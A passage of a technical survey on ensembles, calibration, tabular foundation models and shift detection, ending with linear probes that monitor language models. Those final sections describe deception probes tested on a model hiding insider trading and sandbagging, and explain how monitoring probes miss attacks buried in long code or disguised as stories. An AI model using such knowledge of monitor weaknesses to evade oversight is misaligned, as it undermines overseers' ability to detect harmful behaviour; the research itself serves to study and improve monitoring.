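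The methods that did best on sleep recordings avoid the problem with the black pixels. Every member of a deep ensemble is a MAP estimate, so its weights are near zero where the training data don't determine them, and averaging the members keeps those weights near zero. The members differ mainly in how they use inputs that varied in training. SWAG uses weights from late in training, after the L2 penalty has shrunk the undetermined ones.

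An ensemble can be robust without closely matching the true posterior. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) found that modern single-basin methods matched HMC's predictions on CIFAR-10 better than deep ensembles did. Yet averaging over several basins generally improved both accuracy and calibration on a range of real shifts in images and text.

The shifts also differ, because noise on MNIST activates inputs that were constant in training, whereas a new laboratory mostly alters signals that already varied. The millions of windows from 169 recordings probably vary in all but a few input directions. This part of the explanation is untested, because Sørensen and colleagues did not run HMC.

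Using Bayesian neural networks as the members of an ensemble has mixed effects. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, found that large plain ensembles consistently beat Bayesian ones on source data, but the Bayesian ensembles did better on out-of-distribution measures. In the sleep study, MultiSWAG matched or beat the plain ensemble on source data, while under shift, which of the two did better depended on the network and the measure.

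### Accuracy with few training examples

A small sample can cause the same failure as a shift. Fifty MNIST images vary along at most 49 of the 784 directions, so the posterior equals the prior along the other 735, but new digits from the same source vary along some of these. Izmailov and colleagues measured the consequences with the two-layer network.

| Training images | MAP | HMC |
|---|---|---|
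| 50 | 66.4 | 53.4 |
| 100 | 74.3 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 90.2 | 90.3 |

Bayesian averaging is often recommended for small samples, but here it cost 13 points with 50 images and made no difference with 1,000.

Exact methods may be better suited to tables with few columns, since even a small sample varies along most directions. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that, for networks with about 700 weights, sampling from the posterior beat the Laplace approximation, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks on tabular regression. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) uses the members of an ensemble as starting points for sampling and improves on that ensemble in accuracy and uncertainty. Neither result involves a distribution shift.

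Plain ensembles improved accuracy in small samples more reliably. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, trained 30 networks on each of five small image datasets. The table compares a single network with the average of all 30. The last column adds temperature scaling after averaging.

| Dataset and training images | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble | ECE, ensemble then temperature |
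|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 66.5 | 70.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| Imagenette, 1,000 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 14.5 | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 46.8 | 55.3 | 5.4 | 17.8 | 2.1 |
| Diabetic eye disease, 5,000 | 61.3 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Accuracy rose on all five datasets, by between 1.2 and 8.5 points.

### Calibration with few training examples

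Calibration got worse on the same five datasets, because averaging makes predictions less confident. For example, suppose three networks each rely on a different cue, each cue is right 80% of the time independently of the others, and each network gives its answer a probability of 80%. Each network is then perfectly calibrated.

When all three networks agree, their average confidence is 80%, but they are right 98.5% of the time. When one disagrees, the average confidence in the majority answer is 60%, but that answer is right 80% of the time. Overall, the ensemble's accuracy is 89.6%, compared with 80% for a single network, while its average confidence is only 70.4%. Rahaman and Thiery prove that averaging always lowers confidence relative to accuracy unless the networks agree completely. The effect grows as the networks disagree more.

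This improves calibration if the single networks are overconfident enough and harms it otherwise. Rahaman and Thiery had trained their networks with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and so discourages extreme probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, a single network had a calibration error of 7.0 with mixup and 20.7 without it. When they trained on all of CIFAR-100 without mixup, the single networks were overconfident, and averaging reduced the calibration error from 9.8 to 5.9. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) likewise found lower error and better calibration for ensembles of ten networks, in experiments with 200 to 10,000 training samples.

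The fix is to average the networks' predictions first and then fit one temperature to the average on held-out data. In the example, dividing the ensemble's log-odds by 0.3 turns 80% into 99% and 60% into 79%, close to the true frequencies. On the full CIFAR-100 data, calibrating the average gave an error of 3.4, compared with 13.2 for calibrating each network before averaging. Fitting one temperature takes little data. On CIFAR-10, 50 held-out images were enough to reduce the error from 13.9 to 4.9 on average, though the result varied with the choice of images. *Something for (almost) nothing* (2023) uses unlabelled data to improve the calibration of ensembles trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

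Rahaman and Thiery also combined few examples with a shift by training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and testing on noisy ones. Accuracy was 59.4% for a single network and 64.6% for the ensemble. The calibration error rose from 6.6 to 15.1 with plain averaging and fell to 1.7 with a temperature fitted after averaging. The experiment covered only one kind of noise, and a temperature chosen on source data may be wrong for a larger shift.

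### Ensembles of pretrained networks

Developers with only a thousand images usually fine-tune a pretrained network, which makes it harder to build a varied ensemble. Networks fine-tuned from the same weights tend to stay in the same loss basin, so they differ less than networks with separate random starts. In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) compared ways to address this on 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Average accuracy was 70.6% for a single fine-tuned ResNet-50, 74.9% for an ensemble that differed only in the random seed of fine-tuning, and 76.8% for an ensemble of networks with different pretraining. A single network with 40 times as many weights reached 76.2%.

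Varying the pretraining also helped under shift, raising average accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet by 2.2 points compared with ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning. However, these networks trained on all of ImageNet.

Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembles did not help when they fine-tuned large language models. Variational inference on the last layer was much more accurate, and SWAG was best calibrated. The ensembles may have failed because their networks shared a starting point and ended up nearly identical, so averaging them changed little.

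Pretraining can also supply the prior. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) uses SWAG to fit a Gaussian around the pretrained weights, then widens it and uses it as the prior for the new task. This prior acts like an L2 penalty towards the pretrained weights, but penalises movement in some directions more than others. On CIFAR-100, it did better across training-set sizes than a penalty that was equal in all directions, and averaging over the posterior improved results further.

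*Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* (Harvey and Petrov, 2024) repeated the comparison with more carefully tuned baselines and 5 to 300 examples per class. Ordinary fine-tuning did far better than earlier comparisons had reported. Priors learned from pretraining gave no useful gain on two datasets, gains of 1.5 to 3 points on two others, and a gain of more than 8 points on a fifth. A prior with the same variance in every direction was competitive with the more elaborate one, so most of the benefit seems to come from where the prior is centred.

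## Pretrained classifiers for small tables

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) learns in advance, from millions of simulated tables, how to turn labelled rows into a Bayesian-averaged prediction. It can then classify rows of a real table without any change to its weights, whereas methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo compute the average anew for every dataset. The best-known PFN is TabPFN, first released in 2022 for small tables such as patient records. Its users do not choose a penalty strength, because the regularisation comes from the simulated tables.

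### Learning to predict from simulated tables

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method. It requires a prior over tasks, in the form of a program that generates random rules linking features to labels. The network is a transformer, the same type as in language models. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random task from the prior.
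2. Generate a table of rows with features and labels from this task.
3. Hide the labels of some rows.
4. Give the network the labelled rows D and the features x of the other rows, for which it outputs label probabilities q(y | x, D).
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the log loss, −log q(y | x, D), on the hidden labels.

A small example shows why the result is Bayesian. Suppose the prior contains two equally likely tasks without features. In the first, 20% of patients are ill, and in the second, 60% are. A simulated table starts with two ill patients, followed by a well one. The probability of this sequence is 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.032 under the first task and 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.144 under the second, so the second has posterior probability 0.82. The Bayesian estimate of a fourth patient's risk of being ill is therefore 0.82 × 60% + 0.18 × 20% = 53%.

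The fourth patient is ill in 53% of the simulated tables that start with these three patients. The log loss is lowest when the network outputs this frequency, so training pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer without anyone computing a posterior. The prior shrinks the estimate below the 67% observed in the table, much as a penalty would.

Müller and colleagues prove in general that, up to a constant, the average loss equals the KL divergence between the exact Bayesian prediction and the network's. For Gaussian processes, where the exact prediction has a formula, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones.

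### TabPFN's prior

The original *TabPFN* (2022) handled up to 1,000 rows, 100 numerical features and ten classes. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) extended it to 10,000 rows and 500 features and added support for categorical features and missing values.

The prior generates each table from a random causal model, a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which. For each row, random noise enters at the graph's starting points and follows the arrows through small neural networks, decision trees or steps that turn numbers into categories. Each arrow adds more noise. The program then picks some points in the graph as features and one as the label, and may distort the values or delete some. Pretraining on about 100 million such tables took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

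To classify real patients, a developer enters the labelled rows and the new ones together, and the network returns the probabilities in a single pass. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) describes these networks (PFNs) as "pre-tuned, but untrained" predictors. They therefore avoid the cross-validation that made ridge unreliable on small patient samples.

### When the real data lie outside the prior

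The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over tables from the prior, so it does not cover tables that the prior would never generate. For example, *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) reports that a network trained on simulated data gave mostly spurious results when the simulator did not cover the true process.

Nagler shows that adding labelled rows removes the variance of a PFN's predictions, but removes the bias only if each prediction depends mainly on labelled rows similar to the row being predicted. The transformer design did not ensure this.

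Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, identify a further problem. In TabPFN's prior, the same causal model generates features and labels, so the features are evidence about the labelling rule. As rows accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the task with the smallest sum of two per-row KL divergences, one measuring misfit to the features and the other misfit to the labels given the features.

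Suppose the prior contains only two tasks and neither matches the real data. Task A has a feature misfit of 0.5 per row and a label misfit of 0.1, while task B has 0.2 and 0.3. B has the smaller total, 0.5 against 0.6, so after 100 rows the posterior typically favours B by about e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1, even though A predicts the labels better. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. If the prior drew the features and the labelling rule independently, the posterior would concentrate on the best label fit available. The theorem does not show how often this problem occurs in real tables. Dependence between the features and the labelling rule also has a benefit, since a PFN that they trained to use unlabelled rows was more accurate than a matched one that used only labelled rows.

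The usual prior does not include distribution shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining draws the labelled rows and the rows to classify from the same process. TabPFN has therefore learned to predict as if no shift had occurred.

### Accuracy against boosted trees

The standard competitors on tables are boosted trees such as CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM. Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with them on 29 classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows. They rescaled AUROC on each dataset so that the worst method scored 0 and the best 1. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost 0.752; after tuning, they averaged 0.952 and 0.822. These averages show that TabPFN was usually near the top, but not how large its lead was in unscaled AUROC.

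*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets, but by only 0.015 in AUROC on average. The relative gain tended to shrink as datasets grew, although the largest gain was on a dataset with 100,000 rows.

Results on medical data are mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset and XGBoost scored 0.828, but both scores varied between runs by more than this difference. TabPFN-3 was clearly behind on two intensive-care databases, scoring 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.759 to XGBoost's 0.792 on eICU.

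Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, found that TabPFN sometimes beat lasso, a simpler model, even on data that met lasso's assumptions.

### Calibration on small patient samples

A patient's true risk is unknown in real data, so *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) used simulated patients with known risks. Ebrahim registered the analysis plan before simulating the patients. The study compared three PFNs (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with logistic regression using Firth's correction and a re-estimated intercept. The 48 main settings combined four relations between predictors and risk, event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and samples of 200 to 3,000 patients.

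With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, Firth's correction gave median calibration slopes of 0.72 to 0.75, so its predictions were too extreme. TabICLv2's slopes were 0.83 to 0.85. TabPFN-3.5's predictions were slightly too moderate, with median slopes of 1.02 to 1.19 across samples of 200 and 500.

The advantage was narrower on the main measure, the average distance between predicted and true risk. TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to Firth's correction in 44 settings and better in the other four, which all had 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. But the margins for equivalence were so wide that a model that predicted every true risk perfectly would have counted as only equivalent to Firth's correction in 12 of the 48 settings.

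The main settings also had only eight predictors. Ebrahim drew another 1,000 designs at random, with 4 to 30 predictors. The PFNs had a clearly lower calibration error than Firth's correction in 25% to 38% of these designs, mostly those with few patients and many predictors. Their error was not clearly higher in any of the designs.

Pretraining did not remove the need for a large sample. With 3,000 patients and event rates of 10% or 30%, Firth's correction, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 produced models whose average risk, calibration intercept and slope were all close to ideal in only 63% to 83% of samples. At an event rate of 3%, the share was 35% to 50%.

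TabICLv2 did much worse, largely because by default it divides its logits by a temperature of 0.9, which makes every prediction more extreme. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%, the model was well calibrated in 8% to 13% of samples. Changing the temperature to 1.0 raised this to between 62% and 71%.

### Classifying the features of other networks

TabPFN can also replace the last layer of an image, text or audio network, because the network's features are tabular data. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 frozen networks, 14 datasets and 5 to 1,000 examples per class. The table shows the mean ranks of nine classifiers across 22,820 comparisons, where 1 is best.

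| Classifier | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 3.27 | 2.12 | 2.93 |
| Logistic regression | 3.20 | 3.33 | 3.96 |
| CatBoost | 5.53 | 5.22 | 5.97 |
| LightGBM | 6.67 | 5.94 | 4.58 |
| XGBoost | 7.05 | 5.75 | 5.16 |

TabPFN ranked best on both measures of predicted probabilities, while logistic regression was slightly more accurate. With five examples per class, logistic regression was 78.7% accurate and TabPFN 74.2%. TabPFN led or tied with 50 or more examples per class.

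The other classifiers used default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the differences. In tests with 100 or more examples per class, applying temperature scaling to the other classifiers removed TabPFN's advantage in calibration error. But TabPFN still had a lower log loss, and applying temperature scaling to it as well gave the best results overall.

TabPFN also helped after fine-tuning. With 5 or 20 examples per class, fine-tuned networks averaged 67% accuracy with their own last layer and 74% when TabPFN replaced it. TabPFN on the original frozen features reached 71%.

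### TableShift before and after pretraining

On the TableShift benchmark, Gardner and colleagues compared 19 tuned methods without pretraining, including boosted trees, neural networks designed for tables, and robust objectives such as group DRO, IRM and CORAL. No method consistently beat boosted trees. Several robust objectives narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, but by lowering source accuracy rather than raising target accuracy. Methods designed for label shift often lowered both.

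Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models on three of these tasks: predicting loan repayment, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. AUROC generally fell under shift, with gaps between 0.003 and 0.060. Models that did better on the source also tended to do better on the target, as with earlier methods.

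The study did not include boosted trees, so it cannot show whether pretrained models lose less than boosted trees do. It also classes TabPFN as pretrained on real tables, but Hollmann and colleagues pretrained it on synthetic ones, so the study's comparison of pretraining data is unreliable.

Domain shift can also damage calibration, which AUROC does not measure. In Ebrahim's tests on real patients, the event rate fell from 80% to 55% between two groups of stroke patients and rose from 4.9% to 19% between two groups in sepsis data. No model stayed well calibrated under either shift. Refitting the intercept and slope on 500 local patients reduced the calibration error from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023 for stroke, and from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033 for sepsis. The same correction did harm in simulations without a shift when the model already had data from 3,000 patients.

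Under covariate shift alone, the results can be better. Zhang and colleagues found that TabPFN sometimes outperformed a method designed for this problem.

Researchers have also tried putting shifts into the prior by training Drift-Resilient TabPFN on simulated tables whose causal models change over time. Nguyen and colleagues found that it lowered target accuracy by 1.4 points on average across 14 datasets. However, half of these datasets contained images or text, and their shifts may have little in common with gradual change over time.

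### Robust adaptation to small groups

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, measured worst-group accuracy in predicting income from US census data, with each group defined by a personal attribute and a label. Within three states, TabPFN-3 averaged 79.6% accuracy over the groups but only 66.8% in the worst one. The newer TabPFN-3.5 scored 79.8% and 67.1%.

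A simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests why small groups do badly. TabPFN-3 gives each labelled row a weight and adds up the weights for each label. The simulated data had two large groups, each with 45% of the rows, and two small groups, each with 5%. For a typical new row from a large group, 97% of the weight fell on labelled rows from the same group. For a small group, the figure was 23%, so its predictions depended mostly on rows from other groups.

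Their method changes these weights. If the network represents the new row by a vector u and labelled row i by a vector kᵢ, the weight of row i is proportional to

exp(kᵢ · (s(u) ⊙ u)),

where a small network s rescales each coordinate of u. The method trains only s, which has 8,320 weights, or 0.016% of the model. One version estimates groups by clustering rows with the same label, then applies group DRO to these groups. The other obtains predictions from several subsets of the training data and minimises the worst loss over mixtures of them. Neither requires true group labels.

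In the simulation, adaptation with estimated groups raised the small groups' weight on their own rows from 23% to 56%. On five other datasets, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6% and mean group accuracy from 73.8% to 79.3%. The gain in worst-group accuracy depended on the objective, since training the same small network with the ordinary loss gave only 47.3%. Applying group DRO to the whole model gave 69.0%.

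The gains on the census data were smaller and less consistent. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training state → test state | TabPFN-3 | Estimated groups | Mixtures of subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona → Arizona | 59.9 | 70.4 | 69.3 |
| Michigan → Michigan | 63.5 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| Massachusetts → Massachusetts | 77.0 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Arizona → Massachusetts | 61.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Michigan → Arizona | 59.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
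| Massachusetts → Michigan | 71.9 | 66.4 | 70.5 |

Both versions lowered worst-group accuracy whenever the training data came from Massachusetts, where the unadapted model was already strongest. Mean group accuracy also fell, so the other groups did not gain enough to compensate. Without group labels, a developer could not have told Massachusetts apart from the states where adaptation helped.

### Detecting harmful shift

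An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and look for signs that it has become unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues propose a detector called CALD that needs no labels for the new data:

1. Set aside some labelled source rows as anchors.
2. Take a batch of 128 new rows and record the model's predictions for them.
3. Train the model's output layers for 50 steps to classify the anchors correctly while contradicting its recorded predictions for the batch.
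4. Record the loss on the anchors, then restore the original weights.

If the batch comes from the source, its rows resemble the anchors, so the two aims conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can contradict the predictions for it with little effect on the anchors, and the anchor loss falls further. CALD repeats the procedure on 50 source batches and raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of theirs. With settings fixed in advance, the chance of an alarm when there is no shift is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%.

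Nguyen and colleagues tested 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table shows, on average, how often their detectors caught the seven harmful shifts and how often they correctly raised no alarm on the seven harmless ones. The third row gives results for a much simpler detector based on the model's confidence in its top label.

| Detector | Harmful shifts detected | Harmless shifts left unflagged |
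|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Confidence in the top label | 95% | 45% |

CALD with TabICL detected as many harmful shifts as the confidence score and raised fewer false alarms. With TabPFN, it missed many more, detecting only 19% of shifted batches of tissue slides. These results may be optimistic because Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using data known to be shifted, though they report similar average performance with a fixed learning rate.

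Some false alarms are unavoidable because CALD responds to changes in the inputs, which lower accuracy only if they bring more of the rows that the model gets wrong. CALD is not designed for pure label shift or for concept shift, which can leave the inputs unchanged.

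## Probes that monitor language models

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a larger, frozen network. Developers use probes to monitor language models. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that monitor Google's language model for requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe requires far less extra computation than having a second language model read every conversation. But probes are prone to over-fitting, because each activation vector contains thousands of numbers and the developer may have only a few examples of the behaviour that the probe should detect. They also face distribution shift, because users will write things unlike the training texts.

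### How a probe is trained

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own vector of activations, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect labelled texts, such as true and false statements.
2. Run the language model on each text and record the activations at one layer.
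3. Reduce them to one vector x per text, for instance by taking the last token's vector or the average over all tokens.
4. Fit a classifier to these vectors. For a linear probe, the score of a new text is w·x + b, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The language model's weights stay fixed, so training cannot distort its features as fine-tuning can. The probe must still find weights for thousands of inputs, though, and many different weight vectors w usually fit a small sample perfectly. Three common kinds of linear probe choose their weights differently:

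- **L2 logistic regression** minimises the log loss plus an L2 penalty.
- **Difference of means** sets w = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activation vectors of the positive and negative examples. It has no penalty strength to tune.
- **Sparse-feature probes** first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network, trained without labels, that rewrites each vector as a much longer one in which almost every number is zero. Ideally, each number in the new vector stands for one recognisable concept. The developer keeps the features whose averages differ most between the classes and fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them.

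### Sparse features on 113 tasks

Sparse-feature probes rely on the assumption that a few features are enough to detect the behaviour. If so, the probe has few weights to estimate and should need fewer examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and texts that mention a living room.

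They measured what sparse features would add for a developer who already has five ordinary methods, including L2 logistic regression and boosted trees. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC, first from the five and then from the five plus the sparse-feature probes, and compared the two choices on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they selected a sparse-feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes to the options slightly lowered average test AUROC.

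Kantamneni and colleagues tested 20 sample sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples, and adding sparse-feature probes brought no meaningful improvement at any of them. Results at the smallest sizes are hard to interpret because many methods had perfect validation scores and the procedure broke ties in favour of the sparse features. But plain logistic regression also did better on average than the sparse-feature probes in a direct comparison.

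To test label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels, and sparse features again did not help on average. They also tested a dataset with naturally occurring label errors, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models changed 25% of its labels. Probes trained on the original labels were all about equally accurate on the corrected ones. On the sentences whose labels had changed, however, a probe with a single sparse feature did best and logistic regression did worst. A probe with only one feature has little capacity to fit the annotators' mistakes. Its overall accuracy was no higher than that of the other probes, so it must have made more errors on the remaining sentences.

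Under covariate shift, sparse-feature probes often did worse than logistic regression. The eight shifted test sets included translated texts, altered names and harder versions of two language tasks. For the living-room task, one feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, which suggests that it depended partly on English wording.

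Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank eight features by relevance from their written descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC under shift by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but did not help on a third. These gains were small compared with the losses from the shift. Even the relevant features did not transfer well, so irrelevant features were only part of the problem.

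### One to ten positive examples

A developer who wants to detect a rare behaviour may have thousands of negative examples and only a few positive ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra negatives help. Their two tasks were to detect spam emails and to detect answers in which Llama-3.3-70B, under pressure from the prompt, contradicted its response to a neutral prompt. They trained probes with either as many negatives as positives or all available negatives, which were 1,750 emails and 340 answers.

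With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

The difference of means shows why the gains are limited. If an activation has variance s within each class, the estimated difference between its class means has variance

s/n₊ + s/n₋,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With three of each, this is 0.67s. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 0.33s. Extra negatives can therefore remove at most half of the variance of a balanced sample, and the rest depends on the positives. With 100 of each, the variance is already down to 0.02s, so there is little left to gain.

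The extra negatives hardly helped under domain shift. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, adding the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives, but the share of spam detected fell by 3.1 percentage points at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless messages. Extra ordinary emails improve the estimate of what ordinary emails look like but contain no information about text messages.

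Tyagi and Heimersheim kept the penalty strength fixed in their main experiments, because a developer with three positive examples cannot spare any for tuning. They also had a language model write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real ones. Using ten or twenty times as many positives made the probes worse, probably because they over-fitted to the language model's style.

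### Does the L2 penalty hurt under shift?

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) seem to have found a case where regularisation does harm. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained probes on textbook versions of 400 questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones, and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles.

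L2 logistic regression had an average AUROC across four language models of 0.775 on textbook prose, 0.728 on patients' language, 0.696 on colloquial language and 0.631 on abbreviated clinical notes. These figures use the layer that scored best on the test data for each style. When Mishra and colleagues chose the layer on textbook prose alone, the average drop from textbook prose to the other styles grew from 0.095 to 0.160. A layer chosen on the source domain may be wrong for the target, as may a penalty tuned on the source.

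On clinical notes, the difference of means beat logistic regression by 0.070. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the L2 penalty, which the difference of means lacks, ties logistic regression too closely to the textbook style. Mathematically, however, the penalty should probably make logistic regression less tied to that style.

Let π be the share of positive examples, and suppose that logistic regression minimises the average log loss plus λ Σⱼ wⱼ², with no penalty on the intercept. When λ is very large, the weights are tiny, so every example gets a predicted probability of about π. The slope of the average log loss with respect to w is the average of (predicted probability − label) · x, which is then

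−π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋).

At the minimum, this slope and the slope of the penalty, 2λw, must add up to zero. This gives

w ≈ π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)/(2λ).

As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero, but its direction approaches the difference of means. Shortening w doesn't change AUROC, so the difference of means has the same AUROC as L2 logistic regression with an extremely strong penalty. As λ approaches zero on linearly separable data, the direction of w approaches the maximum-margin direction described earlier.

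A small example shows why a strong penalty can make a probe more robust. Suppose one input reflects whether an answer is correct, averaging +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A second input reflects a quirk of textbook wording, averaging +0.1 for correct answers and −0.1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With plenty of data and almost no penalty, logistic regression gives the second input 40 times the weight of the first because the second varies so little. The difference of means gives the second input a tenth of the weight of the first. The table shows accuracy on textbook prose and on a new style where the second input's standard deviation rises to 0.5.

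| Probe | Textbook | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, almost no penalty | 98.7 | 59.9 |
| Difference of means | 84.4 | 84.3 |

The penalty in the medical experiment was probably weak. Mishra and colleagues set C, the inverse of the penalty strength, to 1. In the usual software, with 800 training examples, this corresponds to λ of about 0.0006 in the formula above. Whether that is weak depends on the scale of the activations, but in several conditions nearly all the predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and a strong penalty would have kept them near 0.5.

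A stronger penalty might therefore have helped on clinical notes, and repeating the experiment with several values of λ would test this. The stronger penalty would probably have reduced accuracy elsewhere. In an earlier evaluation of the same probes, whose tests included some training questions, the difference of means was 0.059 better on clinical notes but worse on textbook prose (by 0.022), patients' language (0.014) and colloquial language (0.010). So a developer who tuned λ on textbook prose would have had little reason to choose the stronger penalty.

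### Deception probes that learned the wrong direction

A probe can fail under shift because the activations lack the information it needs or because training picked the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026) separated these two explanations in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained L2-regularised logistic regression on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B answered honestly or deceptively. The three test sets contained reports by a simulated stock trader who may be hiding insider trading, the trader's replies when asked to confirm the report, and answers in which the model may be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

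For comparison, they trained other probes on labelled examples from each test set. These probes could use only the 100 principal components with the most variance in the role-play data. The table shows AUROC on held-out examples.

| Test set | Trained on role-play | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

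The activations therefore contained enough information to detect deception in all three settings, but the direction learned from role-play did not capture it well.

Yoo and Skapars then used labelled target data to choose which components the probe could use, but fitted the weights on the role-play data alone. With about 8 to 15 components, AUROC rose by 0.22 on the trading reports and 0.23 on sandbagging. The role-play data were good enough to fit the weights once the misleading components were removed.

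Finding those components without target labels is harder. Keeping the same number of highest-variance components worked only for the trading confirmations, where transfer was already good. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe worked no better than using all the activations. These results give little reason to expect ordinary penalties to help, because an L2 penalty shrinks low-variance directions most and an L1 penalty tends to keep the inputs that are most useful in the source.

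A language model did somewhat better. Yoo and Skapars showed it the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values of each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the trading reports, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The descriptions add outside knowledge, much as the separate penalties for known and unknown predictors of blood pressure do. However, the evidence comes from one language model and one training set, and Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar ranking of sparse features much less useful.

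### Penalties or broader training data

The medical experiment suggests that λ can matter under shift, but the largest improvements in other studies came from changing the training data or the probe's design. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on much longer ones, including attack requests inside large amounts of code. A probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99.1% of these long attacks.

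The average fails because the code has far more tokens than the request. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, while ordinary tokens each score −1. The average is +2 with 100 ordinary tokens, so the monitor can raise an alarm, but it falls to about −0.999 with 900,000. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not change the average's sign.

The table compares this probe with four others. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. The windowed probe computes such an average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest. The maximum probe adds up the highest token scores from 20 separate sets of weights. The last column is for attacks that another language model disguised as part of a story.

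| Probe | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
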